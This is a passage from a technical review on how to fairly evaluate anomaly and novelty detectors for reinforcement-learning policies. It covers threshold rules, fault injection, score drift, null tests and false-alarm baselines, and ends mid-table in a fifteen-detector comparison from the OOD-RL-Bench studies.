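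Zollicoffer and colleagues say only that they tuned RIQN to improve performance on larger observations, so it is unclear whether the tuning favoured RIQN in the comparison. If they chose the settings that worked best on the test novelties, RIQN had an advantage that it wouldn't have in deployment. But with those settings, RIQN also raised far more false alarms than the KL bound did. A higher threshold would have reduced them but slowed detection. Because the two detectors' false-alarm rates differed so much, their detection delays are not comparable.

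When the damping in Cartpole increased strongly, RIQN's alarm was off by an average of 1.66 steps, compared with 25 for the KL bound. But RIQN's AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than guessing, so it was probably fast because it raised alarms all the time. Zollicoffer and colleagues suspect the same of its fast results in DeepMind Control generally, and mention a false-positive rate as high as 68 per cent on Cartpole.

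The type of input may have hurt RIQN more than the tuning did. Danesh and Fern tested it on states with 4 to 28 readings, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues gave it images, even in control tasks where researchers normally use positions and velocities. RIQN runs a separate CUSUM for each reading. If any one of them can raise the alarm, and each does so falsely on one step in 10,000, then 28 independent readings would produce a false alarm on about 0.3 per cent of steps, and the 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 greyscale image would produce one on 34 per cent. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but settings that suit a short list of readings may not suit an image.

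AUROC needs no threshold, so comparing AUROCs avoids the tuning problem, but not the problem with images.

### Is a bound without a threshold free of choices?

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tuned the threshold of their own PP-Mare, which ranged from 0.5 on Freeway to 7 on the walking robot Walker. Only the KL bound used the same rule in every environment.

That rule still depends on choices, such as using zeros for the missing history. Zollicoffer and colleagues propose testing the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance in place of KL divergence in future work. They also suggest that the size of the latent may affect the bound's reliability. Any of these choices could change when the detector raises an alarm.

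Leakage, though, depends more on when choices are made than on how many there are. A detector with ten settings fixed in advance gets a fairer test than one with a single setting adjusted after every result. The bound predates the selection of the Atari and DeepMind Control tests.

Having no threshold also has a drawback, because an operator who would accept more false alarms in return for faster detection has nothing to adjust. Adding a constant to one side of the inequality would solve this by introducing a threshold.

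### One detector, two threshold rules

A threshold rule can greatly change a detector's results even if nobody has tuned it on the test faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag et al., July 2026) set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on held-out normal transitions. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors but the longest average delay, at 271.9 steps out of a possible 334. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their normal scores, so the differences in delay partly reflect the threshold rules.

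In their November paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of its normal scores. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps.

The July study also used one LunarLander policy and nine faults, while the November average covers ten policies in each of six environments and only four faults. But the selection of faults can't explain most of the gap. July's nine delays add up to 2,447 steps. Five of the nine faults are missing from the November average. Four of those account for 1,280 steps and the fifth for at most 334, so the four faults used in both studies must have averaged at least 208 steps in July. The threshold rule is probably the main reason for the gap, although the policies, environments and fault strengths changed too and no experiment varied the rule alone.

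Setting the threshold at the maximum normal score makes it depend on a single extreme value. If the model's worst normal error comes from one hard touchdown, that error sets the threshold for the whole flight. Collecting more normal data can raise the threshold but never lower it. A percentile stabilises as data accumulate, but a threshold at the 95th percentile produces false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps.

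A delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive at that rate, because a detector that flagged 5 per cent of steps at random would raise its first alarm after an average of 19 steps. In LunarLander the fault begins a third of the way through a 500-step episode, so about eight false alarms would come before it. An operator who stopped the lander at the first alarm would almost always have stopped it before the fault occurred. These figures are rough because false alarms tend to cluster in practice. A few missed faults may also have raised PEDM's average delay.

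DEXTER+C's threshold rule is closer to an operator's needs. Mittag and colleagues take the detector's highest score in each normal episode and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima, so about 5 per cent of normal episodes should raise an alarm. But they have only 20 calibration episodes, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two most unusual ones. Because this rule is stricter than PEDM's, DEXTER+C's average delay of 131.8 steps can't be compared directly with PEDM's 12.5.

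### The nine faults of OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench creates its test faults with nine *injectors*, programs that each introduce one kind of fault at a chosen onset. A severity *v*, from 0 to 1, controls the strength. The November paper defines them as follows:

| Fault | Change after onset | How applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | Adds random noise to each reading, with *v* times the reading's normal standard deviation | In the recording |
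| State-feature dropout | Sets each reading to zero with probability 0.8*v* | In the recording |
| Correlation break | Shuffles a share *v* of the readings over time | In the recording |
| Regime switch | Shifts every reading by 2*v* standard deviations and multiplies its spread by 1 + 2*v* | In the recording |
| Observation delay | Replaces each state with one from up to ten steps earlier | In the recording |
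| Stuck actuator | Repeats the last executed action with probability *v*, or freezes some of a robot's controls | Live |
| Dynamics scaling | Multiplies every change of state by 1 + 1.5*v* | Live |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Multiplies the change of state by 1 − 0.8*v*, but only for a chosen kind of action | Live |
| Gradual drift | Raises the dynamics scaling factor slowly from 1 to 1 + 1.5*v* | Live |

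The July version of action-conditioned dynamics enlarged state changes instead of shrinking them, so the two papers' results for this fault are not directly comparable.

Novelties of equal severity can differ in how hard they are to detect. At a severity of 0.5, dropout sets each reading to zero with a probability of 0.4. At least one of LunarLander's six continuous readings is then zero on 95 per cent of steps, which is easy to notice. A delay of the same severity is harder to notice because it replaces each state with a genuine state from five steps earlier.

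The choice of faults can decide which detector appears best. In the July study, PEDM averaged an AUROC of 0.782 on observation delay and the three faults that alter the dynamics directly, while a detector based on simple statistics of recent observations averaged 0.680. On the other five faults, the statistics-based detector led by 0.966 to 0.947. A benchmark without the four harder faults would therefore have favoured it over PEDM.

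Nasvytis and colleagues designed their test faults and their detector, DEXTER, together. They criticised earlier benchmarks for using noise that was independent from step to step, predicted that existing detectors would miss correlated noise, and introduced tests that contained it. Such tests can reveal a type of fault that existing detectors miss, but they are a poor measure of how well DEXTER handles faults in general, especially since its feature library includes autocorrelation, the property that the tests changed. Their additional tests on established benchmarks are better evidence of that.

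### Altering a recording or the running environment

For a recorded fault, Mittag and colleagues let the policy complete a normal run, then alter the stored states but not the stored actions. For a live fault, they change the simulation while the policy is running, because otherwise the states would not match the actions that the actuators executed.

They consider a recorded fault faithful if it affects only the observations. This is correct when the fault is in the connection between the robot and its monitor, because the policy still receives accurate readings. But a broken sensor usually gives the policy wrong readings too. Danesh and Fern, like Nasvytis and colleagues, corrupt the observations before the policy receives them, so the fault also affects its actions.

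Altering only the recording pairs corrupted states with actions that the policy chose from clean ones, which may favour some detectors. Suppose a lander's policy fires the main engine whenever the speed of descent exceeds 1. The true speed is 0.5, but a faulty sensor adds 1 and reports 1.5:

| | Reading the policy receives | Action | Pair the detector receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fault | 1.5 | Engine on | 1.5, engine on |
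| Recorded fault | 0.5 | Engine off | 1.5, engine off |

The live fault produces a state–action pair that is common in normal flight, while the recorded fault produces one that never occurs in normal flight. A detector that scores these pairs could flag the recorded fault immediately and miss the live one at that step. A dynamics model might also find the recorded fault easier to detect, because it has never learned what follows a fast descent with the engine off and may predict poorly even if the physics are normal.

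A policy's reactions to false readings could make a novelty easier or harder to detect with marginal-state detectors. The policy may fly into unusual states, which these detectors can flag, but it may also steer the false readings back to normal. In the example, the lander would keep braking until the reported speed fell to 1, and the reading would then look ordinary while the lander hovered and wasted fuel. In a recording, the reported speed would stay too high all the way down, so a permanent shift such as a regime switch may be easier to detect there.

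One result from Mittag and colleagues fits this analysis. When they delayed the recorded observations in Breakout, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.482 with states alone and 0.624 with state–action pairs. The policy still saw current screens, so its actions did not match the delayed screens that the detector received. If the delay had also affected the policy, this mismatch would have disappeared. The result is only weak support, because the state–action version also smoothed its scores and calibrated them separately at each step.

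Neither of Mittag and colleagues' papers tests the same sensor fault both recorded and live, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could matter a great deal for the November study, whose main comparison uses three recorded faults and only one live fault.

Recorded faults have an advantage for research because the faulty and fault-free versions come from the same run and differ only in the fault. With a live fault, the two runs diverge, and the detector may respond to where the agent ends up rather than to the fault itself. Of the eight July detectors, kernel density estimation was the best at detecting a stuck actuator, although it uses no actions, because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states. Live faults can also be unrealistic. In Breakout, for example, the benchmark changes the observations fed back into the loop instead of the full state of the game.

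### Choosing fault strengths without looking at detectors

A researcher can make almost any detector look good or bad by changing the severity of the fault. In the July study, PEDM's AUROC for dynamics scaling rose from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.927 at 0.8.

Danesh and Fern chose fault strengths separately for each environment, partly from pilot tests of the trained policy. A miscalibrated sensor multiplied its reading by 10 in Acrobot but by only 1.25 in HalfCheetah, and sensor faults affected at most a fifth of the readings. Danesh and Fern wanted to avoid immediate failure, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only changes that made the agent fail. Both rules depend on the policy rather than the detector, but the resulting faults differ so much that the two papers' AUROCs are not comparable.

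In the November paper, Mittag and colleagues formalised the choice in a procedure called *detector-blind severity qualification*. For each combination of fault and environment, they ran a pilot policy at a range of severities, using 20 starting seeds. They then measured how much the fault changed the data, without running any detector. The measure depended on the fault and could be, for instance, the typical difference between faulty and fault-free states or between commanded and executed actions.

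A higher severity doesn't always have a larger effect, so Mittag and colleagues fitted a curve that could rise or stay level but never fall. If four severities had effects of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the fitted effects would be 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, giving three distinct levels. They required at least five levels, even after testing a finer range of severities, and chose five severities with effects of about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest achievable effect.

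Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed. The reasons for the 15 exclusions were:

| Fault | Excluded environments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observation delay | Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Ant | Effect fell as severity rose |
| Dynamics scaling | HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Ant | High severities made the simulation unstable |
| Gradual drift | HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Ant | High severities made the simulation unstable |
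| Action-conditioned dynamics | HalfCheetah, Humanoid | Too few distinct levels |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | LunarLander, Ant | Chosen action too rare or too common |
| Correlation break | Acrobot | Too few distinct levels |

The exclusions for observation delay may arise because a running robot repeats its movements. A delay close to a full stride returns a state much like the current one, so a longer delay can change the data less than a shorter one.

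Only Gaussian noise, dropout, regime switch and the stuck actuator passed the screening in all six environments, and the main comparison uses only these four. Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six common faults. They lowered the minimum to four after seeing the screening results but before evaluating any detector, so they could not have used detector results to choose a minimum that favoured one. The individual screening decisions stayed the same.

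The procedure prevents researchers from picking a severity that suits their detector, but the faults that pass may still favor some detectors over others. The common set excludes observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest faults in the July study, and every fault that directly scales the environment's dynamics. Actions and transitions should matter most for these excluded faults. Three of the four remaining faults are sensory anomalies. Mittag and colleagues report the other 15 admitted combinations separately and draw no conclusions about the excluded combinations.

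The five strengths are also only a ranking within each combination. Noise may be much easier to detect than a stuck actuator, even with each at 20 per cent of its largest effect. Mittag and colleagues measured the effects on one pilot policy, so the same severity may affect the policies in the main test differently.

### Giving detectors equal access

Even when the faults and thresholds are fair, one detector may outperform another because it had more information. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million transitions from the finished policy. Their KL bound used a world model trained alongside the policy, so the model also learned from the policy's early mistakes. This is a practical advantage, since an agent with a world model already has this broader experience. But if the KL bound performs better, the reason may be the experience rather than the formula.

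Mittag and colleagues controlled access more closely in November. For each policy, they recorded 30 normal episodes for fitting detectors, 20 for estimating the usual score at each step, 20 for setting thresholds and 20 for testing, all with separate random seeds. They gave all detectors the same state representation and fixed Breakout's random projection before collecting any data.

Even with equal data for fitting, the comparison is not completely equal, because ACTI used the 20 additional episodes for step-by-step calibration and averaged its scores over time, while PEDM did neither. At the middle severity, averaging alone raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, so a fair comparison of the underlying models would give PEDM the same treatment.

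Mittag and colleagues tested the contribution of ACTI's backward model with a second version, ACTI-Forward, which omits it but keeps the same forward model, calibration and averaging. They write that without this control they would have credited the wrong part of the detector for its success.

Model size and computing time varied much more. The table gives medians over the six environments:

| Detector | Parameters | Time to fit | Time to score one transition |
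|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Not reported | 0.003 seconds | 0.04 microseconds |
| Single forward model | 7,510 | 3.8 seconds | 0.6 microseconds |
| ACTI | 15,020 | 7.3 seconds | 1.7 microseconds |
| PEDM | 130,360 | 44 seconds | 222 microseconds |
| DEXTER | Not reported | 980 seconds | 18,439 microseconds |

A robot that chooses 50 actions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. PEDM would use about 1 per cent of that time, so ACTI's higher speed might make little difference. DEXTER would use 92 per cent, and in Breakout it took 117 milliseconds, almost six times as long as this robot has.

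Effort is harder to equalise, because researchers usually know their own detector best and spend the most time improving it. Mittag and colleagues limited this advantage by fixing ACTI's 20-step window and their three main comparisons before seeing detector results. But they had already published the nine faults in July and tried action conditioning in a pilot study. ACTI's designers therefore already knew the kinds of fault in the November test, although the exact strengths were not chosen with detectors in mind.

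Mittag and colleagues warn that future detectors may overfit their public set of faults, and recommend testing on *held-out* fault families, which developers don't use to design or tune the detector. Each family has to be used entirely for development or entirely for testing. Gradual drift, for example, is only a slower form of dynamics scaling, so testing on one is not an independent test of a detector tuned on the other.

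### A checklist for a new environment

1. Train several policies, ideally ten as in the November study, and freeze them. Do not replace policies that make detection difficult.
2. Record separate normal episodes for fitting, calibration and testing. Store the commanded and executed actions separately, and give detectors only the commanded ones.
3. List the fault families and reserve some for the final test. Keep close variants in the same group, and if possible let someone outside the detector's development team choose the reserved faults.
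4. Apply a fault live if the policy would respond to it. Alter a recording only if the fault would affect the monitor but not the policy.
5. Choose fault strengths from their effects on the environment or policy before running any detector. Report every excluded fault and the reason.
6. Give all detectors the same normal data, state representation, length of history and number of tuning attempts. Report model size, fitting time and scoring time.
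7. Set all thresholds with the same rule, using only normal data. Match the false-alarm rates before comparing delays, preferably by counting episodes with any false alarm.
8. Check the test itself. A fault of zero severity should reproduce the normal run exactly, and shuffling the actions should not change the scores of a detector that uses only states.
9. Write down the main comparisons and freeze all settings. Then run the reserved faults once and publish every result, including the random seeds and software versions.

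## Measuring detection within an episode

Even with fair faults and thresholds, a researcher has to choose which normal steps to compare with the faulty ones. The easiest choice is the steps before the fault begins in the same episode. Danesh and Fern evaluated RIQN this way, labelling each step of a test trajectory as before or after the injection, calculating an AUROC for that trajectory, and averaging the results over 1,000 trajectories per fault. The faulty steps always come later than the normal ones, so anything that changes with time can look like a detection.

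### Score drift

A detector's scores can rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong, an effect called *score drift*. According to Mittag and colleagues, a learned model's errors typically grow late in an episode, particularly near its end or when a robot touches something. Both conditions apply when a lander reaches the pad, since it makes contact near the end of the episode.

Suppose that a detector's normal score rises by 1 at every step and that a fault at step 4 adds 0.5:

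| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score with a fault from step 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Comparing steps 4 to 6 of the faulty run with steps 1 to 3 gives an AUROC of 1. The same comparison on the fault-free run would also give 1, so the score is not evidence of fault detection. Danesh and Fern injected faults at random times, which keeps the results from depending on a single moment. This does not remove the effect of drift, because the faulty steps still come last in every trajectory.

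Scores can also fall over time, as Zollicoffer and colleagues expect of both their world-model detectors after the first few steps. If a fault begins later, the high early scores count as normal in a within-episode comparison, which makes the detector look worse than it is. Some of their novelties, such as a longer limb, begin at step 1, so an alarm caused only by the start of the episode would look like an immediate detection.

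### The null test

A null test measures drift by looking for a fault that does not exist:

1. Record fault-free episodes with the trained policy.
2. Choose the same onset as in the real tests, and label every later step "anomalous".
3. Score the episodes and calculate the AUROC from these false labels. Without drift, it should be about 0.5.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues ran this test on LunarLander with a pretended onset at step 166 of 500:

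| Detector | AUROC with no fault |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 |
| PEDM | 0.675 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.376 |

Lyapunov divergence, a method from the study of chaotic systems, finds the stretch of normal data most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two move apart. With real faults, its within-episode AUROC averaged 0.901, but most of that apparent success also appeared in episodes without a fault. By contrast, kernel density estimation scores tended to fall during an episode, so a within-episode comparison would understate the method's accuracy.

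One could try to correct for drift by subtracting the null result:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adjusted}}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{null}}+0.5$$

The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the six-step example, the adjusted value is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The correction removes the fault's real effect along with the drift, because the raw AUROC was already at its maximum and could not rise when the fault was added. Mittag and colleagues therefore use the adjusted value only as a diagnostic.

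They repeated the null test in their November paper on transition irreversibility. Eight of the fifteen detectors significantly distinguished "before" from "after" in fault-free runs. These included PEDM, the marginal-state detectors and ACTI, even though ACTI calibrates each step separately. Its calibration corrects the average and spread of the scores at each step, but the shape of their distribution can still change.

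Ensemble disagreement drifted in July but not significantly in November. A null test with one policy in one environment therefore can't show whether a detector will drift elsewhere.

### Matched-time comparison

A better solution is to take the normal scores from the same part of a fault-free episode:

1. Run the policy with the fault and keep the scores from the onset onwards.
2. Obtain a fault-free run with the same random seed. For a recorded fault, this is simply the original recording.
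3. Keep the fault-free scores from the same steps.
4. Calculate the AUROC with the first set of scores as anomalous and the second as normal.

If the onset is at step 167, for example, the comparison uses only steps from 167 onward in both runs. Both sets contain the same steps, so elapsed time can't explain a difference between their scores. A recorded fault that changed no scores would give exactly 0.5.

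In the six-step example, the faulty scores are 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, and the normal ones are 4, 5 and 6. The faulty score is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The name "matched-time" is slightly misleading here, because AUROC compares every faulty score with every normal one. Each faulty score is higher than the normal score from its own step, but 5.5 is lower than the normal score of 6 from a later step. Drift after the onset can therefore lower the AUROC when a fault raises the scores, but it can't make a fault that has no effect on the scores look detectable.

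This may be why calibrating each step separately raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.009 even in a matched-time comparison. The calibration also shortened its average delay by 16 steps. Without it, a single threshold has to be set above the highest normal scores of the whole episode, so a fault that occurs when normal scores are lower can score below the threshold.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, matching times lowered Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, barely better than guessing, but lowered PEDM only from 0.935 to 0.874. Subtracting PEDM's null result from its raw average would have given 0.760, a much larger correction than matching times gave.

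The measured benefit of using actions also depended on the method of comparison. In a pilot study with one policy and within-episode comparisons, action conditioning appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. Mittag and colleagues found a gain of only 0.010 when they matched times and used ten policies per environment. Drift could explain part of the difference, because ACTI drifted significantly in the null test and its state-only version did not. The pilot's single policy may also have been unusual.

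Mittag and colleagues checked that matching had not also removed the real signal. Because neighbouring scores are related, they divided each faulty run and its fault-free partner into blocks of 25 steps, then randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "normal" within each pair of blocks. Across 1,000 rounds of swapping, the true labels gave a significantly higher AUROC than the swapped ones for all fifteen detectors. Lyapunov divergence passed with an average AUROC of only 0.630, so passing shows that a detector has some signal but not that it is useful.

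### Live faults and diverging runs

With a live fault, the paired runs share a seed and a step number but soon visit different states.

Suppose a weakened engine delays a lander's touchdown from step 280 to step 320. At step 300, the fault-free lander is standing on the pad while the faulty one is still descending. A detector that always scores flight higher than standing will appear to detect the fault at that step, even if the descent looks normal. A detector that always scores standing higher will appear to miss it.

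Mittag and colleagues include these consequences deliberately. An operator benefits from an alarm whether it responds to the broken engine or to the lander's unusual position afterwards. But including them makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about how a detector works. Comparing each faulty step with normal steps at a similar height, as well as at the same time, would help separate altered physics from altered timing.

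### What random alarms can achieve

A detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

Consider a detector that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random with probability *p* at each step. Its first alarm after onset comes, on average, at step 1/p, and its chance of staying silent through *n* normal steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 166 normal steps, the results are:

| Alarm probability per step | Average first alarm after onset | Chance of no false alarm before onset |
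|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20th step | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100th step | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1,000th step | 85% |

The first row corresponds to an average delay of 19 steps, because an alarm at the onset itself counts as zero.

Some of the fastest results in *OOD-RL-Bench* look much less impressive in light of this example. The detector based on time-series features was the fastest on delayed observations, with an average detection delay of 72.6 steps. But its AUROC was only 0.533, and random alarms on about 1.4 per cent of steps would have been just as fast. CUSUM was the fastest on the fault that affects only one action, with a detection delay of 145.9 steps and an AUROC of 0.470. Many of these alarms would probably have occurred without any fault.

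In the November study, nearly all detectors raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps, which makes their delays easier to compare. The average delay was 11.1 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM, somewhat shorter than the 19 steps expected from random alarms. Mahalanobis distance had an average delay of 53.1 steps, apparently much slower than chance, yet its AUROC was a respectable 0.827, so the random-alarm example must leave out something that affects delay.

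### Alarms that come in clusters

Real scores are correlated in time. If a lander enters an unusual but harmless descent, its score may stay high for many steps, so that a single disturbance produces a run of false alarms. Other episodes may have none.

Suppose that false alarms come in runs of 20 steps, with random gaps averaging 380 steps between them. The detector still flags 5 per cent of normal steps, but the other figures change greatly:

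| | Independent alarms | Alarms in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal steps flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of no alarm in 166 normal steps | 0.02% | 61% |
| Average delay by chance, up to 334 steps | 19 steps | about 210 steps |

Compared with the second column, Mahalanobis distance is no longer slower than chance, and PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps could be excellent. We can't tell whether it is from the share of steps flagged, because that share doesn't determine how many episodes contain a false alarm. An operator who has to inspect the robot after every alarm cares more about how many episodes contain alarms, or how many separate runs of alarms occur, than about how many steps are flagged.

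Smoothing makes false alarms more likely to cluster. ACTI averages its last 20 scores, so successive averages share 19 of their 20 values. Its false alarms may therefore come in longer runs than PEDM's, even though both detectors flag the same share of steps.

A null test can also provide the right baseline for delay. The researcher would measure the time from the pretended onset to the first alarm in the fault-free partner of each faulty run, and report the average beside the real delay. Neither of Mittag and colleagues' papers reports this null delay.

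There is still good evidence that some detectors are fast. In Mittag and colleagues' tests at the middle fault strength, ACTI's average delay was 6.2 steps with its usual smoothing and 2.2 without it. If the unsmoothed version also flags about 5 per cent of normal steps, chance can't explain such a short delay, whether or not its alarms cluster.

### Steps or episodes?

The random-alarm calculation applies only to per-step false-positive rates. Zollicoffer and colleagues report false-positive rates for RIQN of 24 per cent on Freeway and 17 per cent on Boxing, but don't say whether these are shares of steps or of episodes.

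The conclusion about RIQN's speed on Freeway depends on whether its 24 per cent false-alarm rate is per step or per episode. When the cars became invisible or changed colour at step 100, RIQN's alarm was off by an average of 2.87 and 2.62 steps respectively. Random alarms on 24 per cent of steps would have an average delay of 3.2 steps, ignoring any alarms before step 100. RIQN was therefore hardly faster than chance if the rate is per step, but very fast if only 24 per cent of normal episodes contained an alarm. Its AUROCs of 0.938 and at least 0.99 make real detection more plausible.

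The Boxing results don't fit a detector that raises independent alarms on 17 per cent of steps. Such a detector would raise an alarm about every six steps, but when the two boxers switched places at step 300, RIQN's alarms were off by an average of 509 steps. An alarm before the switch could be off by at most 300 steps, so many of the alarms must have come very late. The 17 per cent may be a rate per episode rather than per step, or the alarms may cluster heavily. In either case, the random-alarm table cannot be used to judge RIQN's delays in this study.

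The KL bound's false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent is ambiguous in the same way. It would be excellent as a share of episodes, but if it is a share of steps, a rate of 1 per cent with independent alarms would produce a false alarm before step 100 in 63 per cent of episodes.

### When the clock starts

Measuring delay from a fault's first observable effect is fairer than measuring it from injection, because no detector could have found the fault earlier. Delay from injection measures how long the fault went undetected, which depends partly on the policy's route.

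The first observable effect can be difficult to define. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure the delay for a disabled boxing arm from when the agent first tries to use it. For gravity that gradually becomes stronger in Seaquest, however, they measure from step 300, although the first change may be too small to see. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures the delay for gradual drift from when the drift is injected. At a severity of 0.8, the agent's movements are only 12 per cent larger than normal after 20 steps, so part of the measured delay is the time the fault takes to grow.

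Another problem arises when an alarm is already active when the fault begins. Mittag and colleagues count the first step after onset with a score above the threshold as the detection, so a false alarm that began earlier and continues can count as an immediate detection. Requiring a new alarm after onset would avoid this, but a detector whose alarm was already active could then appear to miss the fault.

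Danesh and Fern's score compares each observation with a forecast made Δ steps earlier, so a sensor that suddenly fails can raise the score immediately. They write that predicting Δ steps ahead imposes a minimum delay of Δ, but this minimum applies only if the detector has to wait for a forecast made after the onset.

### Detectors that never fire

An average delay must also account for episodes with no alarm. If a detector misses a share *m* of episodes and takes *d* steps on average in the others, recording each miss as the *H* steps remaining after onset gives

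$$\text{average delay}=(1-m)\,d+mH.$$

If each missed fault is counted as a delay lasting the rest of the episode, a detector that misses 10 per cent of faults and detects the others in 10 steps has an average delay of 42 steps when 334 steps remain after onset. In a 1,000-step episode with the onset a third of the way through, the average rises to 76 steps, although the detector is no slower. The November averages combine environments with 500-step and 1,000-step episodes, so a miss counts for about twice as much in the longer ones.

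The average also doesn't show whether a detector misses faults or detects them late. In July, PEDM averaged 334.0 steps on the fault that affects only one action, so it raised no alarm before the end of any episode. Its average of 297.3 steps for scaled dynamics could come from many misses and a few quick alarms, or from alarms that were nearly all late. Leaving out the misses would be worse, because a detector that reacted only to the easiest episodes would then look very fast. Reporting both the share of missed episodes and the median delay over all episodes is clearer. The median doesn't depend on the value chosen for a miss, as long as the detector catches the fault in more than half of the episodes.

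### Why policies are the unit of replication

A test with 20 episodes of 334 faulty steps each has 6,680 faulty steps, but far fewer independent observations. Successive steps are correlated, and all the episodes share the same policy and fitted detector. If that policy flies unusually smoothly, faults may be easier to detect in every episode.

If AUROC varies between policies with a standard deviation of σ_P, and between episodes of the same policy with a standard deviation of σ_E, the standard error of the average is

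$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{PE}},$$

where *P* is the number of policies and *E* the number of episodes for each. More episodes reduce only the second term. With σ_P = 0.05 and σ_E = 0.10, the results are:

| Test | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 policy, 20 episodes | 20 | 0.055 |
| 1 policy, 200 episodes | 200 | 0.050 |
| 10 policies, 20 episodes each | 200 | 0.017 |

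Treating the 200 episodes from one policy as independent would give a standard error of only 0.007, about a seventh of the correct value.

Danesh and Fern used 1,000 trajectories for each fault but only one policy per environment. The July benchmark also used one policy, and its confidence intervals come from resampling episodes. Both studies can measure precisely how well a detector works with those policies, but not how much the results would vary between training runs.

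The November study used ten policies per environment, so it can estimate this. Mittag and colleagues averaged the results within each policy, then calculated confidence intervals by resampling policies. They also fitted the learned detectors with three random seeds, but those repeats do not count as additional policies.

AUROC can differ widely between policies. On HalfCheetah, the Mahalanobis detector for state–action pairs had an average AUROC of 0.877 across ten policies, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.798 to 0.938. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between policies, so a study that tested only one of them could easily have reported an AUROC below 0.8 or above 0.95.

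Even these intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Mittag and colleagues resampled policies but kept the six environments and the faults fixed, so the intervals indicate what to expect from newly trained policies under those conditions, but not in a new environment or with a new fault.

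## Results when both kinds of detector face the same tests

Most papers on novelty detection for policies compare a new detector with two or three others on faults chosen for the paper. Mittag and colleagues ran two broader comparisons. In July 2026 they tested eight detectors on one LunarLander policy to demonstrate *OOD-RL-Bench*, and in November they tested fifteen detectors in six environments with ten policies each. Both times they compared faulty steps with fault-free steps from the same part of an episode, so drift in scores over an episode can't explain the rankings.

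### One policy and nine faults

PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state from the current state and action, came first in July with an average AUROC of 0.874. Time-series features, a classical detector, came second with 0.839. It summarises a window of recent observations with simple statistics, such as averages and spreads, and measures how unusual the summary is. Kernel density estimation (0.730), ensemble disagreement (0.720), the autoencoder (0.705) and Mahalanobis distance (0.649) followed. Lyapunov divergence (0.539) and CUSUM (0.495) were close to guessing. Ensemble disagreement, the only other detector that predicts the next state from the action, finished fourth, so using actions did not guarantee a good result.

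The best detector depended on the fault:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Correlation break | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| State-feature dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Regime switch | Kernel density estimation | 0.997 | 1% |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density estimation | 0.919 | 51% |
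| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

Classical detectors did better on five faults and PEDM on four, including all three that alter the dynamics directly, as one would expect of a dynamics model. But on dynamics scaling, time-series features were close behind at 0.899. PEDM led them by much more on delayed observations (0.697 against 0.533) and on the fault that affects only one action (0.636 against 0.489), though it did badly on both. To catch 95 per cent of the steps with delayed observations, it would have to flag 85 per cent of normal steps.

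Kernel density estimation performed best on the stuck-actuator test because it responded to the unusual states that followed the fault, so Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this result as a diagnosis of the actuator. Even on this test, it would have to flag half of the normal steps to catch 95 per cent of the faulty ones.

These results cover one policy and mostly one strength of each fault. For example, PEDM scored 0.927 on dynamics scaling at the strongest of five severities, but averaged 0.791 across all five. The top two detectors differ by only 0.035, so another policy might have reversed their order. Time-series features beat PEDM on LunarLander by 0.913 to 0.885 in November, when the tests used ten new policies and a different selection of faults.

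### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The November comparison uses the four faults that passed the screening in every environment: Gaussian noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. Four of the fifteen detectors are new. ACTI compares a forward and a reverse prediction, and STI is the same detector without actions. Occupancy is a Mahalanobis distance for state–action pairs, and ACTI+O combines ACTI with Occupancy.

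The table also shows whether each detector uses actions and whether its score depends on several steps. The last column gives the time to score one transition, in microseconds.

| Detector | Actions | Several steps | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Yes | Yes | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI+O | Yes | Yes | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| STI | No | Yes | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
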